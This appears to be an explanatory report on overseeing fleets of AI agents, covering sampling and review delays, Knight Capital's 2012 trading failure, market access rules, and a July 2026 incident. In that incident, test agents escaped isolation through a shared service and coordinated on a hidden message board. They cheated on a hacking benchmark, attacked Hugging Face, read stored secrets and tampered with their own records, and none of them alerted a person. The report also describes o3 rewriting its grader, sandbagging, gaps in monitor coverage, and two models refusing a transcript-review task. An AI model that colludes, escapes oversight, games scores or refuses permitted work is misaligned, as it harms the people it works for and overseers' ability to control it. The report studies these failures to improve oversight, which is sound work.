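Suppose 1,000 agents each take one action a second, and a computer picks 1% of the actions at random for review. At midnight, a bad update makes every action fail. On average, the first failure picked for review is the hundredth, which happens 0.1 seconds after the update. If a reviewer reads it at noon, the agents will have taken another 43.2 million bad actions by then.

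If the computer samples a share *f* of actions, the agents take *r* bad actions a second and the review delay is *D* seconds, the average number of bad actions before anyone can stop the fleet is

1/*f* + *rD*.

The table applies this formula to the fleet of 1,000 agents.

| Share sampled | Review delay | Bad actions before anyone can stop the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 hours | 43,200,100 |
| 100% | 12 hours | 43,200,001 |
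| 1% | 1 minute | 60,100 |
| 0.01% | 1 minute | 70,000 |
| 1% | 1 second | 1,100 |

Sampling every action instead of 1% would prevent 99 of the 43 million bad actions. Cutting the delay to a minute would prevent more than 99% of them, even with a much smaller sample.

By contrast, a broker who sends one bad message an hour will, with 1% sampling, send 100 on average before one enters the sample, and only 12 more during a 12-hour review delay. Doubling the sample would nearly halve the total. With these settings, once bad actions come faster than about eight an hour, more of them happen during the delay than before one is sampled. A firm used to supervising brokers could therefore easily focus on raising the sampling percentage for agents when it should be shortening the delay.

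A larger sample can even lengthen the delay. Sampling 1% of this fleet's actions produces ten a second to review. At a little over two minutes each, reviewing them would keep 1,440 people constantly busy. With half that many reviewers, a queue would form, and an action sampled a day later would wait 24 hours for review.

Fifteen people could do much better by always taking a fresh action instead of working through a queue. Each review would take a little over two minutes, so the fleet would take roughly 150,000 bad actions before the first verdict. With fifteen people, a new review would start about every ten seconds, and the third verdict would arrive about 20 seconds after the first. One failure wouldn't be alarming in a fleet that normally fails 1% of the time, but three in a row would be. This arrangement would still need people on duty day and night with the authority to stop the fleet.

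### Knight Capital, August 2012

Stock trading reached machine speed long before AI agents did. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a brokerage firm that handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares, lost over $460 million because of a software error that lasted about 45 minutes. The account below comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of its findings.

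Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. SMARS still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was supposed to stop sending orders once the customer's order was filled, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter that triggered the stop and never retested the function.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would begin on 1 August. The code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the eight SMARS servers, and nobody checked the work. When the programme began, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg.

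That server received 212 customer orders and kept sending new orders for them. SMARS sent millions of orders, which produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion of shares.

Knight made about 1,500 unwanted trades a second, so a 1% sample would have included one almost immediately. But the average trade was for only about 100 shares, and a reviewer looking at one alone would probably have seen nothing odd. The error would have been obvious only to someone who compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it, and Knight had no control that did this.

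Knight also had an early warning. Between about 8:01 and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

Senior staff noticed large positions building up when the market opened. Their monitoring tool could not block orders, raised no automatic alerts, did not show each account's limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made those servers run Power Peg too. A short review delay is therefore not enough if the people who learn of a problem can't quickly stop the system.

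### The market access rule

The SEC had foreseen this kind of accident. In November 2010, it adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, for brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so through them. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the firm takes two minutes to notice, the program can send 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The SEC concluded that controls that do not act before a trade are inadequate for this risk.

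The rule's text, in the Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires controls reasonably designed to reject an order before it reaches the market if the order:

- would take a customer or the firm over a credit or capital limit set in advance
- exceeds sensible limits on price or size, either alone or together with other orders over a short period
- appears to duplicate another order
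- breaks a regulatory requirement that applies before an order is entered.

The rule also kept review after the trade. Surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades, and the firm must review its controls at least once a year, with a certificate from the chief executive.

Cumulative limits matter most in a case like Knight's, where each order was small. Knight's unwanted trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. If the positions grew at a steady pace, they passed $2 million in under a second. A firm might well need a higher limit for ordinary business, but at that pace even an enforced limit of $100 million would have stopped the trading within about 40 seconds.

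The rule did not prevent the accident, although most of it had applied since July 2011 and the rest since the end of that November. Knight had checks at earlier stages, but too few at the point where SMARS sent orders to the market. Its reviews had not considered whether SMARS itself might malfunction. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when another system traded on test data, and had responded mainly by fixing that system. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million, in the first enforcement action under the rule. More recently, FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, lists firms that had not set reasonable order limits or capital and credit thresholds.

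For orders sent at machine speed, the regulator required automatic controls before each order as well as review afterward. Brokers must generally keep those controls under their "direct and exclusive control", because some had been relying on customers' assurances. The same reasoning applies to AI agents. Instructing an agent not to spend more than $500 is like relying on a customer's assurance. A payment system that rejects larger amounts enforces the limit even when the agent ignores or misunderstands the instruction.

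### What FINRA has said about AI agents

The market access rule has no exemption for AI, so a brokerage firm whose agent sends orders to an exchange needs the same limits as any other firm with market access. But the rule doesn't cover an agent that answers customers or changes their account details. For those agents, firms mainly have FINRA's general supervision rule and recent guidance.

FINRA first discussed the risks of AI agents in its 2026 oversight report, released on 9 December 2025, according to the law firm Debevoise in *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA warned that agents might exceed their authority, mishandle sensitive data or take so many steps that their decisions become hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider where a person should be involved and how to restrict what agents can do. The following month, Ruppert wrote in a post that agents may lack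 the predictability that traditional supervision assumes, but said the post created no new requirements.

FINRA's July 2026 proposal would change the rule on retail communications so that firms could send some messages without a principal's prior approval, provided they trained their staff, monitored compliance and kept evidence of both. The consultation closed on 11 September 2026. The proposal is consistent with the approach to trading, because a computer can instantly compare an order with a limit, while a principal has to read an advertisement to judge whether it is misleading.

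Gupta told FINRA in *Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* that when a model drafts ten thousand messages, "reviewing any one of them is theater", and that firms should have to show control over the system that writes them. Gupta is right about reviewing a single message, but a random sample of several hundred would still give a useful estimate of the error rate.

The oversight report for 2027, published on 7 December 2026, goes further than its predecessor. As Almazora reported, FINRA suggests keeping agents away from systems that trade, make payments or modify accounts. Following this advice would prevent many of the fastest and costliest failures, but it would rule out the trade execution agents that some firms have begun to explore. None of these publications has created a binding rule specifically for AI agents.

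### Limits on spending and speed

A limit on agents' actions reduces the damage they can do before anyone notices a fault. It should apply to the whole fleet as well as to each agent, because agents that share a model can all reach their individual limits at once. If 1,000 customer-service agents may each refund $500 a day, a shared fault can cost $500,000 a day. If genuine refunds come to about $20,000 a day, a fleet-wide daily limit of $40,000 would cut the maximum loss by more than 90%.

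Limits sometimes block legitimate work. A product recall could push genuine refunds past the $40,000 limit by mid-morning, and customers would have to wait until someone raised it. If that person raises it without checking why refunds rose, the limit serves no purpose.

A speed limit helps when a fault makes agents work unusually fast, as happened with SMARS. It wouldn't detect the bad update in the earlier example, because those agents failed at their normal speed. Slowing them to half that speed would halve the damage, but also the useful work they do on every other day. Limits also work only for things a computer can count. An agent that gives customers bad tax advice may never exceed its spending limit.

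### Approval for irreversible actions

A late review matters much less when the operator can undo the action. An operator can easily delete an unwanted draft but may be unable to recover a payment to a fraudster. Operators can therefore let agents do reversible work without approval and require a person to approve the rest.

This is practical only if few actions need approval. If one action in 1,000 needed it, the fleet of 1,000 agents would produce a request every second. At the reviewers' pace of a little over two minutes per request, that would keep 144 approvers busy. If one action in 100,000 needed approval, two approvers would be enough. The agents also have to wait for an answer, which removes some of the benefit of their speed.

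Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. They cite research in which experienced software developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also argue that relying on agents gradually erodes the skills an approver needs. If a developer trains agents on these careless approvals, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve.

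The paper argues a position and doesn't report a new experiment. Some of its evidence comes from developers' own accounts, and some from research on other uses of AI, such as a study of brain activity in people writing essays. It makes a good case that approvers become less careful, but it doesn't show how many bad requests a tired approver lets through.

An operator can measure this by planting known errors among the requests, a remedy Mitchell and colleagues recommend. If an approver catches 15 of 20 planted errors, the 95% interval for the true share caught is about 51% to 91%, so a useful measurement takes many more than 20. The system must also prevent harm from any planted error the approver lets through. Other remedies include enforced breaks, rotating approvers between tasks and choosing approvers who don't benefit from approving requests. All of these take staff time. Mitchell and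 colleagues also suggest tracking whether approvers spend less and less time on each request, but warn that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data.

Grouping related actions into one request reduces interruptions and lets the approver see how the actions fit together. It might have helped in a case like Knight's, where the individual trades looked normal. But the system has to hold the whole group until the approver decides. Similarly, a company can delay irreversible actions by a fixed time. If payments leave the company 24 hours after an agent orders them, a review 12 hours after the order can still stop them, but every customer has to wait a day.

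### Automatic pauses

An automatic pause stops the agents when a measurement, such as refunds per minute or the share of actions that return an error, crosses a threshold. It removes the review delay for any fault that the measurement captures. It also lets staff look for the cause while the system is stopped, which Knight's technicians could not do. The SEC's order mentions that Knight had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in one of its trading groups, but Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally.

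False alarms are the main drawback. A week has 10,080 minutes, so a system that checks once a minute and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm each time will stop the fleet needlessly about once a week. If staff need half an hour to confirm that nothing is wrong, the 1,000 agents lose 1.8 million actions of work. That loss is worth accepting to avoid 43 million bad actions, but only if serious faults are reasonably common. Staff who see a false alarm every week may also begin to restart the fleet without investigating, a form of approval fatigue.

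Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also do damage. For example, the agent might have taken money from one account and not yet paid it into another. The operator therefore has to design tasks so that agents can stop at a safe point, or someone can find and complete the unfinished tasks.

### Gradual release of updates

In a gradual release, an operator updates a few agents first, then the rest if nothing goes wrong. If only 10 of the 1,000 agents receive a bad update, a 12-hour review delay allows 432,000 bad actions instead of 43.2 million. The reviewer should sample those ten agents separately, because a random sample of 1,000 actions from the whole fleet would include only about ten of their actions.

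Gradual release delays repairs as well as improvements. An operator that takes a week to update every agent may leave most of the fleet with a known security flaw for days. An emergency procedure that skips the early stages avoids this delay but exposes the whole fleet to any mistake in the repair.

The early stages also have to test the new version on real work. Knight installed its code on a few servers at a time from 27 July, but the stock exchange's programme did not start until 1 August, so Knight probably learned very little in the earlier days about how the servers would handle the programme's orders. Testing on real work may still not help if the operator measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI did when it tried its GPT-4o update on users who liked being flattered.

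An operator also needs a safe way to restore the previous version. This worked for OpenAI, though it took about a day. At Knight, the previous version contained Power Peg, and restoring it spread the fault from one server to all eight. Operators should therefore test restoring the old version before they release the new one.

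## What happened when about 1,200 AI agents went wrong together in July 2026?

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to message each other, although OpenAI had meant them to work alone. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is a real case for checking the reasoning about shared failures, speed and volume.

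The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details. METR states that, beyond the removals it marks, OpenAI took out nothing important to METR's conclusions. OpenAI published its own technical report the same day, 26 August.

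### From a stuck agent to an attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. Each agent had its own isolated environment with no direct internet access, but they could all install software through one shared internal service.

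Some agents found that they could leave notes for each other in that service, and some exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help, which started the main message board. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it.

Most of this effort went into cheating. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the hidden data for any task. But the paper describing ExploitGym had led them to believe that the scoring system would also check how they obtained the data. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. According to OpenAI, they started with login details already exposed online, exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems, ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

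OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have submitted the answers they already had, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Hundreds of agents had acted on the same false belief.

### How strongly did the agents fail together?

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one model, which OpenAI used only for internal research and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The 95% figure is not strong evidence on its own that copies of a model fail together, because neither account gives the share of launched agents that ran on each model. If 95% of all launched agents ran on the research model, agents on the two models joined the attack at the same rate.

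The tasks provide clearer evidence of a shared cause. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, many of which are probably impossible. They make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. Eckhardt and Lee described this pattern of shared hard inputs.

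Even so, most agents with unsolved tasks did not go to the board. If OpenAI launched 50,000 agents and spread them evenly over the tasks, and 93% of the 1,200 participants had unsolved tasks, then about 10% of the agents with unsolved tasks took part, compared with 0.2% of the others. These percentages are rough, because the published 93% counts tasks, not agents. The formula for copies working on the same task gives an intraclass correlation, ρ, of about 0.07. The true value is probably somewhat higher, because participation must also have varied among the unsolved tasks.

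Agents behaved much more alike once they were in contact. METR identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% quickly joined it. Participation was about 20% early on 11 July, when one agent showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. By that afternoon, nearly every agent on the board was taking part. By comparison, fewer than 3% of brokers with clean records offended in the three years after they gained coworkers with a high rate of past offences.

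The 90% figure covers only agents that were already using an unauthorised channel, mostly to cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes agents that found the board and refused to take part, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical". An agent that left at once would probably not be among the 533. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never used the board. If it launched 50,000, the attackers made up 1.4% of them.

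The agents on the board also had similar reasons for joining. METR had AI analysts classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analysts classified 97 as wanting information about the scoring system or access to it, and only 25 as following an assignment from another agent or a division of labour. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail, but they suggest that most agents did not need an order to join. The agents had the same goal and the same false belief, and they saw the same message at about the same time.

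None of the agents reported the attack to a person. METR searched all of its transcripts for agents that considered reporting it and found between three and six, none of which tried. If hundreds of human brokers had received an improper instruction, at least one would probably have complained.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, the attack lost most of its participants when a large share of the agents on the board, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR does not know why, but thinks an outside process probably shut them down. If so, much of the attack ended the way it had begun, through a common cause that affected many agents at once.

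### How much time was there to stop it?

The table follows the attack from the first message on the main board. The times come from both accounts and are in UTC.

| Time | Event | Hours since the first message |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, 23:00 | An agent posts the first message | 0 |
| 9 July, 02:00 | 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages | 3 |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent shares working Hugging Face login details | 35 |
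| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server first reveals confidential data | 54 |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent first runs a command on a Hugging Face server | 65 |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security alert reaches OpenAI | 253 |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the ExploitGym runs | 259 |

The attack took much longer than Knight Capital's 45 minutes of faulty trading. The agents had used the board for more than two days before they obtained any confidential data from a Hugging Face server, so a daily review could have caught them in time if the reviewer had recognised what they were doing. There was much less time later, when the agents went from the first command on a single server to administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines in less than 13 hours.

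OpenAI's review came more than eight days after the first leak of confidential data. By then, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion on its own, shut the agents out and announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data.

The alert on 19 July came from a security tool that had detected unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems, which agents were now attacking. It did not concern Hugging Face either. OpenAI took another five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs, and in that time agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, from its cloud systems. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July.

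### Too much for the investigators to read

METR's investigators eventually had about 1,300 transcripts, slightly more than the number of participants. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens. A two-million-token transcript is roughly 1.5 million words, or about 100 hours of reading at an ordinary pace. If every transcript were that length, one person would need about 65 working years to read them all.

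The investigators therefore relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. This is about $300 per transcript, though some of the credits were spent on analysing the message board. The AI analysts searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, traced messages to the agents that wrote them and selected passages for people to read. METR says it could not have done a similar investigation in the available time without the AI analysts.

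The investigators also had serious doubts about the analysts' work. One analyst missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators did not notice some of these errors for a while, and expected that there were others they never found. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One analyst, describing an agent that had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless label, did not make clear that the agent was being deceptive.

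METR found it hard to spot-check the analysts' work because they wrote well over a thousand pages and quoted passages that were difficult to understand without a lot of context. Some agents had also tampered with the records of their own actions. The analysts found this tampering in at least 96 transcripts, after an earlier search for deception had missed it. The investigators were also relying on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have noticed any.

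These problems affect some findings more than others. A count of messages or the time of a login can be checked against other records. Claims about why agents acted as they did depend much more on the judgement of the AI analysts.

### What the investigators learned from random samples

METR used small random samples to estimate how much of the incident its records covered. At first it had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test this set, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack. An AI analyst could trace only three of those 15 to an agent in the set. The 95% interval for the share of attack messages that the set covered therefore runs from 4% to 48%.

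OpenAI then searched more carefully and traced six of the same 15 messages to their authors. The interval for six out of 15 runs from 16% to 68%, so the sample no longer showed that the set covered less than half of the attack. The result changed because the first search had missed half of the matches that the second one found, not because of the random draw.

OpenAI settled the question with a larger sample. It drew 2,000 random messages, kept about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those to the set. It estimated the true share at roughly 30% after allowing for missed matches. OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, which it had found with a simple search for the board's location.

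METR repeated the test on the combined set of about 1,300 transcripts. The analyst traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set, though some matches were only likely. METR concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, since its 95% interval starts at 94.6%. The analyst found the exact action that wrote the message in only 93 cases, partly because some transcripts had gaps. METR therefore estimated that its transcripts contained a little over 90% of the activity.

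A sample of 100 messages out of more than 60,000 was enough for this, even though the agents had influenced each other. But the sample came only from the main board, so it provides no evidence about agents that communicated only elsewhere. METR had to look for those separately, and its searches suggested that other channels carried a small minority of the messages.

Samples worked less well for details. In nine of 30 randomly chosen transcripts, the agent had received work that originated with one prominent coordinator. This shows that the coordinator had wide influence, but the 95% confidence interval for the share of agents it reached runs from 15% to 49%. Samples of this size also usually miss rare behaviour. If six of the 1,300 transcripts show an agent considering whether to alert a person, 30 random transcripts have only about a 13% chance of including one.

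### What would a random sample have found?

The table shows the chance that 100 complete transcripts, drawn at random from all the agents OpenAI launched, would have included at least one failure. The exact number of launches is unpublished, so the table covers three possible totals. The calculations use the earlier formula, with 1,200 participants and 700 attackers.

| Agents launched | Participants in 100 transcripts, on average | Chance of at least one participant | Chance of at least one attacker | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance of a participant |
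|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 6.0 | 99.8% | 97% | 49 |
| 50,000 | 2.4 | 91% | 76% | 124 |
| 90,000 | 1.3 | 74% | 54% | 224 |

A modest sample would therefore probably have included an agent that used the board. Failures were far from rare, even though most of the agents behaved properly.

But complete transcripts exist only after the agents have finished, and many of these agents ran for days. A sample of unfinished transcripts drawn early on would have been much less likely to include an agent that was using the board. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted there. If 50,000 agents had been running, a sample of 100 transcripts would have had about a 10% chance of including one of the 53. Four hours before the attack, when at least 533 agents were on the board, the chance would have been about 66%.

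A reviewer could also have had a participant in the sample and failed to recognise it. If each of the 100 transcripts held two million tokens, a person would need five working years to read them. Agents that gave up early would have left shorter transcripts, but OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the board the longer they reasoned. The transcripts that mattered most were therefore probably among the longest. The messages in them were strings of abbreviations that METR's investigators often could not interpret without context.

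The test would have made misconduct harder to see. An agent's task in ExploitGym is to break into software, so a reviewer would expect to find hacking in every transcript. To spot misconduct, the reviewer would have to notice that an agent was attacking the wrong target.

The chance of detecting the problem is considerably lower if reviewers can read a participant's transcript without recognising it. If OpenAI launched 50,000 agents, a reviewer who always recognised the problem would have a 91% chance of detecting it from 100 transcripts. That chance falls to 70% if the reviewer would recognise it in half of the participants' transcripts, and to 21% if the reviewer would recognise it in only one in ten.

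OpenAI's staff had already seen similar behaviour and not stopped it. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an earlier message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the shared service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

On 4 July, heavy use by agents crashed the service. Responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt the service, which erased the old board. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the response did not know about the board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new board the next day. A random sample could have provided a fourth warning, but OpenAI would still have had to recognise it and act.

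A reviewer who had recognised the problem in one transcript could have uncovered nearly all of it. Each participant's transcript pointed to the shared board, and a search for the board's location later found nearly all the other participants. The reviewer would have had the same advantage as with the Danish invoices.

Sampling the shared service might have worked better than sampling transcripts. METR examined the part of the service that held the main board, which contained about 20 million files and folders when OpenAI copied it on 20 July. About 1.2 million of these were messages or pieces of files that agents had sent. METR estimated from a random sample of the rest that over 90% related to cheating on security tests and fewer than 5% looked like ordinary use. A reviewer who opened a handful of entries at random by that date would almost certainly have found something improper. The share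 of improper entries was probably lower earlier in the month, but the reviewer would still have had far less to read than in 100 transcripts.

### The runs that nobody monitored

These calculations assume that the agents' transcripts were available for review. Before the incident, OpenAI had AI monitors that read the reasoning of agents in many of its training runs and in most of its internal coding work. But OpenAI acknowledged that these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

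The ExploitGym runs were therefore outside the sampling frame. OpenAI could have reviewed every transcript that its monitors covered without seeing one message from the July board. Goldman Sachs had the same problem with the messages on its employees' phones. The gap was especially risky at OpenAI because the company had turned off some safeguards to measure how well the models could hack.

OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That would have been early enough to prevent the attack if the team had stopped the runs, but the staff on call had declined to do so in June.

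### What later searches of the logs found

After the attack, OpenAI searched its records for other incidents. OpenAI (2026) reported on 28 July that agents had also used exposed login details to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. It had found nothing else as serious as the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI then had AI monitors review millions of past training and testing runs. The monitors found behaviour that had been building for months. OpenAI traced the first unauthorised file in the shared service to 20 April and the first message on a board to 12 May, when an agent asked whether anyone could upload a file it needed. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them for weaknesses. In that run, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant,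 but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score. Every copy of the resulting model could inherit the tendency to look for such shortcuts, long before the copies had a board for sharing them.

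A random sample of training runs might have revealed the trend earlier if reviewers had known that a stray file or an odd web address could be a message to another agent. Before its later searches, OpenAI had adjusted its monitors to find the kinds of behaviour it had seen in July. The monitors' success with those runs is therefore weak evidence that they would detect a different kind of misconduct the first time it appeared.

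## Can AI reviewers replace the sample by reading everything?

An AI reviewer is a model that reads agents' transcripts and flags suspected misconduct or error. It can read far more than people can, so it is usually much better at finding failures than people checking a small sample. But an operator still needs people to check a random sample to learn how often the AI reviewer is wrong. Without that check, the failure rate it reports can be badly wrong even if it has read every transcript.

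The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one advanced AI agent to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning.

### OpenAI's layered monitoring

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes four automated layers, numbered 0 to 3, after which people respond.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes. A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the basic method of collecting labelled examples and training a simple statistical classifier on the activations. The agent's model computes these numbers anyway, so a probe adds little computation. According to the forum post *rogue ai agents is surface level monitoring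 enough*, OpenAI's probes check every token an agent produces and flag worrying signals for deeper investigation.

A probe can detect a fault only if it leaves a trace in the model's activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports such a trace for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a high score. An agent that deletes the wrong file by mistake may leave no such trace.

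Layer 1 is a reviewing model. IT Brief UK reported that the one OpenAI used in March 2026 had access to a run's whole history, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and their results, and that only suspicious cases went to people. Reading whole runs can reveal violations that sampling single actions might miss. In one case, an agent had split up forbidden work so that no single step looked obviously wrong.

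Layer 2 is an investigative agent, and Layer 3 is an automated investigation. The main reason to stack layers like this is cost. METR's investigators used about $300 of computing for each transcript from the July attack, so reading 10 million transcripts at that rate would cost $3 billion. Those transcripts were unusually long, but even a much cheaper review would be expensive at that volume. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage filter for chatbot conversations, in which a model that needs little computing screens everything and a more accurate one reads only what the first has flagged. Together with other improvements, this cut the computing needed by a factor of 5.4, with similar protection. The first model can be oversensitive because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

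AI reviewers can also shorten the review delay from hours to seconds, provided that a flag stops the agent. Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, planted harmful steps in the plans of agents that checked their own plans for safety. Across five commercial models, 26% to 58% of the attacks succeeded when the software only logged the flags, compared with at most 2% when a flag stopped the agent. On a larger set of tasks, however, 32% still succeeded against one model because the software couldn't interpret its verdicts.

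An AI reviewer may read everything it is given and still miss work that was never sent to it. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) found that, as of July 2026, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover all of the company's agents.

### How much misconduct do AI reviewers catch?

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested AI reviewers on MALT, a collection of transcripts from METR's tests of agents. People had read these transcripts and labelled the misbehaviour in them. The reviewers were GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts.

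Making a reviewer more suspicious helps it catch more misconduct but also makes it flag more harmless records. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-positive rate, the share of harmless records that the reviewer flags. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best reviewers caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do.

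Some of the reward hacking was easy to spot. OpenAI's o3, for example, shared a software library with the program that graded its work, and used this to rewrite the scoring function so that its work always passed. Every reviewer caught this, probably helped by o3's written reasoning, which explained the trick. Reviewers may not always have this help. AISI warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

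The sandbagging figure is weaker evidence because most of the cases were artificial. Researchers typically told a model to sabotage its task, then deleted the instruction from its recorded reasoning. A model that hid its abilities without being told to might leave different traces. Also, if the people who labelled MALT overlooked some misconduct, a reviewer's correct detection of it would count as a false positive.

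### Why most flags are wrong when misconduct is rare

Suppose a log contains 10 million records, of which 10,000 (0.1%) are bad, and an AI reviewer flags 80% of the bad records and 5% of the harmless ones. It would flag 8,000 bad records and 499,500 harmless ones, so only 1.6% of its 507,500 flags would be correct.

This still greatly helps someone looking for failures. A person reading flagged records finds a bad one in every 63, compared with one in every 1,000 in a random sample. If each record is a single action and a person can judge 200 a day, checking all the flags takes about 2,540 working days, compared with 50,000 for the whole log. But a fleet could produce 10 million actions in a day, and the operator would then need about 2,540 people to keep up with the flags. Because more than 98 in 100 flags are false alarms, those people might well become as careless as approvers who face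 too many requests.

The table shows how the result depends on the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Harmless records flagged | All flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 499,500 | 507,500 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 99,900 | 107,900 | 7.4% |
| 0.1% | 9,990 | 17,990 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 999 | 8,999 | 89% |

The lower rows rest on the optimistic assumption that the reviewer still catches 80% of the bad records. A reviewer that an operator has set to flag fewer records would probably miss more of the bad ones.

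Misconduct in tests is often much more common than 0.1%, which makes reviewers look better. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* summarises Hall and Thompson's results as 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. A reviewer with the error rates above would produce that ratio if 4% of the records were bad. At 0.1%, the same reviewer would raise about 125,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

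Later layers can remove many false alarms. Suppose a second reviewer reads the 507,500 flagged records, keeps 90% of the bad ones and wrongly keeps 5% of the harmless ones. That leaves 7,200 bad records and about 25,000 harmless ones, so 22% of the remaining flags are correct. One person could check the remaining records in about 160 working days.

This assumes that the two reviewers make independent mistakes. But the only harmless records the second reviewer sees are those the first wrongly flagged. If the second also wrongly flags half of them, about 250,000 harmless records remain flagged, and fewer than 3% of the flags are correct.

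### What the first layer misses

In this example, the first reviewer misses 2,000 bad records, which never reach the later layers. The operator can count the 8,000 bad records the reviewer caught but can't tell from the flags alone whether it missed 200 or 200,000.

The operator can estimate how many bad records the first reviewer missed by checking a random sample of the unflagged ones. Suppose it sends 5% of them, about 475,000, to the next layer along with the flagged records. On average, 100 of the sampled records will be bad. If the later layers and the people after them recognise all 100, the operator can multiply by 20 and estimate that the first reviewer missed 2,000, with a 95% interval of about 1,600 to 2,400. The first reviewer's detection rate is therefore probably between 77% and 83%.

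The unflagged records to be rechecked have to be drawn at random. Those that came closest to being flagged are more likely to be bad, but rechecking only those would miss the most worrying kind of misconduct, which the first reviewer considers completely harmless.

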